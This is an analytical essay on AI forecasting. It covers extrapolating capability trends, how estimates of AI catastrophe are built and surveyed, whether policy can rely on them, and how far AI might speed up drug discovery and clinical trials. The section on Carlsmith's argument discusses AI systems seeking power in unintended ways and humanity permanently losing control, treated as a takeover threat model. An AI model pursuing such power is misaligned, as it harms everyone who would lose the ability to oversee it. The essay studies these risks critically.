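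So the model got the growth roughly right, but this only weakly supports its forecast of collapse, because the scenarios hardly differ before about 2020 and data up to then can't be used to tell them apart. Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve present the same problem. The collapse depends on assumptions about how technology affects resources and pollution. Critics at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that if those improve by a small percentage every year, without end, the collapse can be postponed indefinitely. Neither side had data to show how long such improvement would last.

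Recht is right that the computer added authority but no evidence about the turning point. His comparison is a weaker objection to short extrapolations. METR's curve over the next year or so corresponds to World3's first three decades, while World3's collapse corresponds to what AI 2027 predicts after AI takes over AI research, a stage for which there are no past measurements.

### When a curve is evidence

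A trend is decent evidence for a short way beyond the data if its causes are still operating. The time horizon METR measures has doubled almost five times since March 2025, and fewer than three more doublings would bring it to a working month. The money, chips and training methods for the next year mostly exist already. It is reasonable to expect month-long horizons by the middle of 2028, on METR's kind of task and at a 50% success rate. A shortage of chips, a pause in development, or reinforcement learning that stops producing gains would upset this forecast.

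People treat the same curve as a law when they extend it to an event far outside the data and leave out the conditions. Two examples are the forecast of an infinite time horizon in 2028 and Altman's prediction that better AI will lead to a repaired climate, for which he has drawn no curve. Another warning sign is a predicted date that stays the same however the inputs change, as in the accelerating version of AI 2027's model.

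It also helps to ask in advance which measurement would distinguish between rival curves. A doubling time of 3.6 months implies a horizon of about 270 hours by November 2027, while one of seven months implies about 90. METR could detect this threefold difference if it had enough long tasks. But if its interval were as wide as the one it gave Claude Opus 4.6, where the upper bound was twelve times the lower, both forecasters could claim to have been right.

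## Probabilities of catastrophe: how they are made and whether to act on them

A trend may show when AI systems will manage month-long tasks, but not how likely they are to kill everyone afterwards. To estimate that probability, people count similar cases in the past, multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to disaster, or ask other people for their judgment.

### Counting past cases

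An estimate of extinction risk based on counting depends almost entirely on what the forecaster counts. The lifespans of mammal species gave a probability of one in 100,000 per decade. *Extinction of the human species* lists five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years, each of which wiped out more than 75% of species. That rate implies a probability of one in ten million per decade, and neither figure accounts for risks from technology.

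Somebody who would rather count inventions can use a rule that comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1 / (n + 2).

Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions, none of which killed everybody. The chance that the next one will kill everybody is then about 0.1%. If only nuclear weapons and engineered germs are similar enough to superintelligence to count, there are just two past cases, and the chance is 25%. Both calculations use the same rule and the same history, so the results differ only because of the forecaster's opinion about what AI resembles.

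Past records sometimes yield a probability of global disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to impacts larger than anyone has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. This works because the same physics governs small rocks and large ones. Nobody knows of a comparable rule that connects an AI system's small failures to a permanent loss of human control.

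### Multiplying premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most careful attempt to build a p(doom) from its parts. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. By existential catastrophe he meant an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, even if it doesn't kill everyone.

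He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the company Good Judgment had superforecasters go through the same premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% |
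| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's reasons for the middle premises matter most. He gave the third only 40% because a system has to be safe only in the situations it will actually encounter, not in every imaginable one. He thought the fourth fairly likely because some developers are less careful than others, though he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. He gave the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about that of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

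In a product, raising any factor by a tenth of its value raises the total by a tenth, so a change of ten percentage points matters more when the factor is low. Moving the third premise from 40% to 50% raises the total from 5.1% to 6.4%, while moving the second from 80% to 90% raises it only to 5.8%. If Carlsmith had been ten points more pessimistic about each of the first five premises, his total would have been 12%, and if he had been ten points more optimistic, it would have been 1.8%. Few people could say confidently whether they hold a belief about the world of 2070 at 40% or 50%.

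Carlsmith says much the same. When he used the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable, the totals were about 1% and 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, about double the original. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by a seventh, for instance from 65% to 74% and from 40% to 46%, would have had about the same effect. He published the new total without new figures for the premises.

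Splitting a question into premises can also bias the answer. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. They may also fail to imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate a later one. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage against its makers' wishes, 40% for the fifth premise might look far too low. To check for such bias, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got nearly the same result. This is weak reassurance because, as he more or less concedes, he already knew what answer the six premises gave.

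In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would instead ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that requires four things, such as a working method of alignment and its use by every leading developer, and that each has an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of not reaching safety. Not reaching safety isn't the same as catastrophe, but a person could easily feel hopeful after reading the first list and doomed after reading the second. Forecasters can address this by trying both lists and looking for the reason they disagree.

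The superforecasters' answers show what the method is good for. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. So they accepted that people will probably build these systems and find them hard to make safe, but thought that people would contain the damage. A bare p(doom) would have hidden this. (Their figures for the premises multiply to 0.2%, although their combined estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Combining people's answers premise by premise loses the fact that the same people may be pessimistic about several premises at once.)

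### Asking people

Most published estimates come from simply asking people, and the answers vary with the event, the group and the form of the question.

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | the same | 0.38% |
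| College graduates, answering in percentages | the same | 2% |
| College graduates, answering in odds | the same | 1 in 30 million |

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament to make people argue. Over four months and four stages, forecasters explained their estimates and then tried to persuade one another. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, it offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. The median estimate for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

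Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the forecasters had been weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if people look to confirm what they already believe when they run little risk of embarrassment. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The first observation has another explanation, because people who think AI will be safe until it becomes very powerful, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should also make ordinary forecasts for the near future and extreme ones for later.

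The 3% estimate comes from an unusual set of experts. According to readers' comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it to find out why they disagreed (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. They looked for questions that would be answered soon and might narrow the gap, but the answer to one of the best they found was expected to narrow it by only about one point. They disagreed much less about the next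 thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Much of the dispute about this century therefore seems to be about how soon AI will become dangerous.

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed them examples of odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimate of the probability of extinction through AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which caused the fall. Wording can't fully explain such instability. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes two surveys by a researcher named Greenberg, each of more than 200 people, that asked the same question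 about existential risk in the same words. One produced a median of 1% and the other 0.00001%.

Most members of the public probably have no stable number in mind and take one from the form of the question. An employee of the institute expected this to affect experts less, because they had already thought about the subject, and superforecasters less, because they work with probabilities. This is plausible, but somebody needs to test it before quoting the experts' 3% as if a different format would give the same number.

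The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), has a better design because it collects separate forecasts for two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. With slow progress, the median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, it is 1%, 5% and 10%. By the end of 2030, people should be able to see which set of figures applies.

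The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. People can check such a forecast, and several like it would show whether the forecasters tend to exaggerate. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Harford describes, therefore has AI systems forecast losses of many sizes, from a thousand lives upwards. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Their record on smaller losses will be useful evidence about their forecasts of larger ones, but only if large disasters happen in roughly the same way as small ones.

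### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments acting on such estimates, though not to academics or companies making them. They argue that a state must justify limiting people's freedom, and that it cannot do so with a number nobody can explain. They mainly have in mind restrictions on releasing AI models that anyone can download.

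They argue that inductive estimates, which rely on past cases, fail because no past case is similar enough. They accept that similarity is a matter of degree. Insurers who use different accident records might get figures for a driver's risk that differ by 20%, which is tolerable. But extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The Laplace calculation, which gave anything from 0.1% to 25%, supports their view.

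Deductive estimates need a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the thief is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. No one understands AI's future that well. Models such as Cotra's biological anchors estimate how much computation advanced AI needs, which has no bearing on whether people will control it. Carlsmith's argument has the form of a deduction, but all six of its inputs are judgments, so it too lacks a reliable theory.

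That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to be visible on the published graph. The written explanations contained speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

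They argue that a good record on other questions can't validate these estimates, because overestimating rare disasters barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the questions covered the full range of probabilities, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

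This is correct, but the numbers are so large because the two forecasters agree on 99% of the questions. A tester who asked only about one-in-a-million events could catch the fault much sooner. A forecaster who gave each of 300 such events a 1% chance would expect three to happen. If the 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. In practice, it would be hard to find 300 independent questions that resemble losing control of AI.

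Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that uncertainty pushes estimates up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The scoring rules reward reporting the mean, which is 3.4%, although the middle value is only 0.1%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, similarly argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and calculates a best estimate of 1.6%. The mean can mislead as a description of what the forecaster thinks, but it is the right figure for a decision, because a person who faces one of those three risks without knowing which has a 3.4% chance of dying. That figure still depends almost entirely on how much weight the forecaster gives to the worst case.

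Shendruk repeats much of this argument for a wider audience and adds that combining many people's guesses produces "a single baseless number". Averaging helps when people's errors are independent, as it did on the tournament's short-range questions, but it doesn't remove an error they share. Nobody knows how much of the error in forecasts of extinction is shared.

Harford has a different objection, which would hold even if the numbers were accurate. He tells of a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want it in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have made the wrong machines. Likewise, a government that accepts a p(doom) of 10% still doesn't know whether to worry about a stolen model, an engineered virus or a gradual handover of decisions to machines.

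### What the replies answer

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving probabilities to events that don't repeat, such as people landing on Mars before 2050 or AI destroying humanity this century. Somebody who calls a Mars landing "unlikely" has already compared it with other things that might happen, and a number makes the comparison precise enough to argue with. This answers Shendruk's complaint that p(doom) is not a statistic, since it was never meant to be one. But it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who say they largely agree with Alexander. They object that these particular probabilities are unreliable, which can be true even if the probabilities are meaningful.

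Molly Hickman replied to them directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked at Metaculus, which runs on such forecasts, and argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows whom to trust, but in the tournament, accuracy about the near future had almost no correlation with views of the distant future. A single extinction forecast would also be almost untestable, even from someone with a perfect record, because survival is only slightly more likely if the risk is 1% than if it is 10%.

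Another common reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to decide whether to act. Carlsmith writes that people's actions express "bets" about the future whether or not they make forecasts. A government that could restrict AI and chooses not to is acting as though the danger is small or the restriction wouldn't work. Governments already make such choices without an agreed p(doom). On 12 June 2026, for example, the United States ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

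This reply weakens the conclusion that governments should leave p(doom) out of policy, but it does not make the estimates more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. For expensive measures, however, that amounts to acting as if the risk were negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this is a forecast about the same unprecedented event and needs the same sort of evidence. Their argument about legitimacy is better. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, and none of these replies meets that burden.

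A final reply is that decision-makers may need only a range. If a measure is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%, it doesn't matter whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is closer to the truth. This is a good answer to the complaint that estimates vary widely, provided the whole range is either above or below the threshold.

### When 1% and 10% call for the same action

A measure is worth taking, on the simplest view, if

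probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the measure.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill a billion people and a government values each life at $1 million. The loss would then be $1,000 trillion. The costs and effects below are made up for illustration.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 1% | Benefit at 10% | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
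| Safety testing | $10 billion | 1% | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| Five-year pause | $20 trillion | 50% | $5 trillion | $50 trillion | 4% |
| Permanent ban | $200 trillion | 90% | $9 trillion | $90 trillion | 22% |

Someone whose p(doom) is 1% and someone whose p(doom) is 10% should both pay for the testing and reject the ban. Their disagreement matters only for the pause. The institute's 2026 panel gave a 2% chance of a disaster of about this size by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With these costs, the median expert should oppose the pause if progress is slow and support it if progress is rapid, so it would be worth spending a lot to find out early which to expect.

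For extinction, the loss is about eight times as large, so testing becomes worthwhile above a probability of 0.0125%, a pause above 0.5%, and a ban above 2.8%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% justifies testing but not a pause, while the experts' 3% is just high enough to justify a ban. The college graduates' estimates would justify a pause if they were asked for percentages, but not even testing if they were asked for odds. A government shouldn't base its policy on an estimate that depends so much on how the question is asked.

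The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability needed to justify any given measure. If the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction can be enough to justify a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Any p(doom) above zero then leads to the same conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust the reasoning.

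The share of risk that a policy removes matters as much as p(doom), but people discuss it far less. If a pause would cut the risk by 5% instead of 50%, it is worthwhile only if p(doom) is above 40%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, the share is negative, and a higher p(doom) makes a pause a worse idea. A commenter on their essay points out a further problem. One can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything and then subtract the effect of a defence, but AI has no such starting point, because companies that want to sell a useful product have to make it do what customers want, which is already part of making it safe.

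Some decisions don't depend on p(doom). A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* imagines a decision-maker who wants to halve a risk and doesn't care whether it started at 27.45%. This makes sense if the money is already in the safety budget. If several measures cost the same, the best one removes the largest share of the risk, however large the risk is. People need p(doom) only to compare safety with something else, such as schools or the medical progress that a pause would delay.

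### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 report for RAND, advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of treating them as precise estimates. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, would matter a great deal, and they would be unready for it without a plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating the early arrival of AGI the same way. A scenario also meets Harford's objection, because it has to describe what happens.

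They suggest different evidence for each kind of policy. Security measures should follow what AI systems have been shown to do in tests, since a model that can help somebody design a dangerous germ is dangerous before it goes on sale. Help for workers can wait for signs of lost jobs or falling wages, although governments have to set up the programmes beforehand. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because a forecast that some event has a 20% chance is little use to an official who wants to know whether a given policy would change that chance.

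Sarma and colleagues propose triggers that should prompt officials to think again, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, but warn against making them automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were expected to challenge it for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. The researchers conclude that people can't specify in advance which thresholds will matter or what the right response will be. The same history could support the opposite conclusion, that officials who haven't committed to anything will find a reason to do nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to commit in advance to a public review within a fixed time after a trigger, while leaving its outcome open.

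Scenario planning reduces the need for probabilities without removing it. No ministry prepares for alien invasion, because officials make a rough judgment that it is too improbable. Preparing for one scenario also uses money that could have gone to another. The report warns that too little preparation could leave dangerous systems in use without safeguards, while rules that come too early could protect large companies from small competitors and prevent an unknowable number of inventions. Its preferred solution is to invest first in things that are useful on any timetable, such as government experts who can test AI systems. This is sensible, but it settles only the easy cases, like the testing programme above. A pause is not useful on every timetable, so officials who have to decide on one must judge how likely the disaster is.

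### Numbers in arguments about values

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, calls risk assessments and forecasts of this kind "technologies of hubris". In her view, as Recht summarises it in *The Doom Franchise*, experts make a political question look technical by turning uncertainty into numbers, and people who can't argue about the numbers lose their say in a decision that affects their lives. Recht also reports the argument of Daniel Sarewitz, another scholar of science policy, that research rarely settles such disputes. Sarewitz argues that each new study gives scientists more to disagree about, so people with opposing values can always find evidence for their side, and politicians eventually put the science aside and decide.

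These two complaints are in tension, since numbers that never settle anything can hardly close a debate. But they may apply to different audiences. The tournament fits Sarewitz's account, as four months of argument between well-informed people changed few minds. Jasanoff's account better describes what happens when a figure reaches people who know less. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would not call someone an optimist even at a hundredth of that figure. If one official reads a number as "fairly safe" and another reads it as "emergency", neither can decide what to do from the number alone.

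Some of the disagreement about AI risk is about values. Imagine a woman with a fatal disease that AI might help to cure within ten years, and a healthy man with young children. Both could believe that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about pausing its development, because a delay could deprive her of a cure and she has less to lose in a catastrophe than he does. In the expected-loss calculation, they disagree about how much harm a pause would do and how large the loss from a catastrophe would be, and expertise in neural networks gives no special authority on either question.

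Values can also affect the probability. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it 95%, while the superforecasters gave it 40%. Part of that gap may come from different expectations about how the machines would behave, and the rest comes from disagreement about whether a future that humans don't control could still be good. Using the superforecasters' figure for this premise alone would have lowered Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 2.2%, without changing what he expected AI to do before it took over.

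## Claims that AI will cure disease and speed up science

Someone with a fatal disease has a reason to oppose a pause in AI development only if AI is likely to produce a cure in time. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed case that it will. He predicts that AI will let biology advance as far in five to ten years as it otherwise would in the next 50 to 100. He thinks the possible results include reliable treatment or prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

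The five to ten years begin when somebody builds what Amodei calls powerful AI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. So the prediction is conditional, which counts in its favour by Popper's standard, and it has a time limit. But nobody has agreed how to tell when the period has begun. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and he used the same definition again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, without specifying who decides whether a system meets it. He also describes a world in which "everything goes right", a condition close to the escape clause Hassabis used for radical abundance.

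Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He calls his own predictions guesses, but he gives enough of his reasoning for readers to check it.

Demis Hassabis has made a larger claim with less evidence for it. In about October 2024, according to *Deepmind chief predicts AI could cure all diseases within a decade*, he told The Times Tech Summit that AI could cure all diseases within ten years. Six months later he gave 60 Minutes roughly the same ten-year estimate, which moved the deadline from 2034 to 2035. In August 2026 he announced that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he runs. *Cure all disease* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should prove its value by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer", but this version of the claim gives no deadline.

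### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei takes his main idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. He thinks people should likewise ask how much extra intelligence would help with a given task when something else is scarce. He lists five things that can be scarce or fixed. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits get in the way, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

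He then argues that the returns are high in the part of biology that matters most. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. A few researchers make most of them, often several each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists could have made many of them years earlier, and small, neglected projects often produced them. Most don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. He stops at ten times because experiments take time and some must follow others, and he is "very skeptical" that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year.

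These arguments have merit, but the evidence for them is mixed. Amodei's main example of an avoidable delay is CRISPR. He says that scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. But they had only noticed odd repeated sequences in 1987, and did not work out that these belonged to an immune system until about 2005. They worked it out because the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which nobody could have spotted before researchers had sequenced enough viruses. Much of the delay therefore came from missing data, which Amodei himself lists as a limit. Once biologists understood the system, they needed only about seven years to build the tool. The repeated success of a few researchers is also ambiguous evidence, because a first discovery brings money, equipment and good students, which can help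 produce later ones.

The next step, from discoveries to cures, is mostly assertion. Amodei writes that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. Treatments do follow, but slowly. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could edit chosen genes, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023.

His figures for cancer are not quite consistent either. He says death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and concludes that people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that rate, the death rate would be 36% of today's level after 50 years and 13% after 100. A 95% cut would take 148 years. Compressing 50 to 100 years of progress would therefore cut the death rate by 64 to 87%, which would still be among the greatest achievements in the history of medicine.

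Amodei says that another doubling of the human lifespan would be "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. But he also says that the first doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and that gain can't be repeated, so a second doubling would need a different cause. Amodei admits that his list of cures is "not based on any rigorous methodology", which seems right.

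### From a better model to a cured patient

A new drug helps nobody until it has passed through a long series of steps. Researchers form a hypothesis about what drives a disease, usually a protein they could block, which they call the target. They design a molecule that acts on the target and test it on cells and animals. Then come three phases of human trials, a regulator's review, and the work of getting the drug to patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual figures for the trials, which come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator:

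| Phase | People | Main question | Time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplying the shares, about one drug in 16 that enters Phase 1 gets through all three. (Other estimates run to about one in ten.)

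Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes 12 years in all, four for discovery and eight for everything afterwards. Then

total time = 4 ÷ (speed-up of discovery) + time for everything else.

| Discovery | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 0.4 years (ten times faster) | 8 years | 8.4 years |
| 0 (instant) | 8 years | 8 years |
| 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years |
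| 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years |

Making discovery ten times faster saves less than a third of the total time, and making it instant saves only another five months. Once discovery is fast, almost all further gains have to come from the trials.

Hassabis's reasoning on 60 Minutes did not separate designing a drug from testing it. Business Today reported him as saying that design takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that he hoped to cut this to months or weeks. His figures are roughly those for the whole process of developing a drug. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) puts all of a drug's research and development at up to 15 years and $2.6 billion, and according to ProMarket, trials and the failures within them make up most of the cost. The reduction Hassabis hoped for would apply only to the design.

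Choosing better drugs to test could help more than developing drugs faster. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass Phase 1 from 70% to 85%, one in 13 would get through all three phases, up from one in 16. If it instead doubled the share that pass Phase 2, one in eight would get through.

Approved drugs still have to reach patients. Amodei argues that medicine has a better record than most technologies because people generally use drugs once they exist, though he accepts that eradicating infections everywhere depends on poverty and inequality. Doctors have been able to cure hepatitis C with a course of pills since about 2014, but around 50 million people still have it.

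### What would have to change in the trials

Amodei anticipated the objection about trials. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but he mainly argues that trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. If AI designs drugs that work very well, the trials can be short. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He suggests that a drug could take about a year from start to finish and that researchers might need "a few tries". Three tries at 1.4 years each would take just over four years, which is less than his five to ten years.

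The statistics support him up to a point. The number of patients a trial needs in order to separate a drug's effect from chance is roughly proportional to

1 / (size of the effect)²,

so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. In trials of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, about 70% of patients ended up with clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 12% on a placebo. For a difference that large, a dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to show that the drug works.

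Small trials would not be enough to show that a drug is safe. If a drug kills one user in 1,000, researchers have to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing one such death, however effective the drug is. Regulators could accept more uncertainty about rare harms and look for them after approval, and many patients with a fatal disease would want them to. But that requires deciding how much risk people should run, which intelligence alone cannot settle.

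Slow diseases are a second problem. A trial cannot show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's until some of the people taking the placebo have developed it. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty for ageing and hopes for biomarkers, measurements that change quickly and stand in for the slow outcome. They would help a great deal, but researchers must first follow people for years to show that a biomarker predicts who stays healthy. COVID-19 vaccines were unusually easy to test because so many people were catching the disease that case rates in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon differed. Governments also paid for factories before the results were in.

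Amodei also hopes AI will produce animal tests, cell tests or simulations that predict results in people much better. This would address the real problem, because fewer bad drugs would reach trials. This part of his answer has the least evidence so far.

### AI-originated drugs in late 2026

As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full FDA approval. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials, and that 60 of them had completed Phase 1. At the FDA's usual rates for passing each phase, about seven of 117 drugs entering Phase 1 would get through Phase 3.

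*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) was the first attempt to measure whether AI improves on those rates. In Phase 1, 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded. The historical norm is about half according to ProMarket but 70% according to the FDA, which would make the advantage much smaller. In Phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is no better than usual.

This pattern is plausible because a drug can pass Phase 1 if the molecule is well made and does no obvious damage, but to pass Phase 2 it also needs a correct hypothesis about the disease. AI seems to have improved the molecules more than the hypotheses. The evidence is thin, though, because the analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, and fewer had reached Phase 2. If ten had finished Phase 2 and four had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 12% to 74%.

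Three drugs have gone furthest:

| Drug | Disease | Stage | Next result | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | psoriasis | FDA review | decision in early 2027 | machine learning, with physics simulations, helped to choose the molecule |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | severe asthma | Phase 3 | late 2028 to early 2029 | optimised an antibody |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | lung scarring | Phase 3 | October 2029 | found the target and designed the molecule |

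Zasocitinib is a doubtful candidate for the title of first AI drug, though it will probably be called that if the FDA approves it. Its target was already known, and the research head of Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Bilodeau also mentions a failure, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI but that did not get past an early trial.

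Rentosertib is the best test of these claims because AI both identified its target and designed the molecule. The drug is designed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue slowly stiffens the lungs, by blocking a protein called TNIK. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, its developer, Insilico, took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing, compared with the usual three to five years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that this figure comes from the industry.

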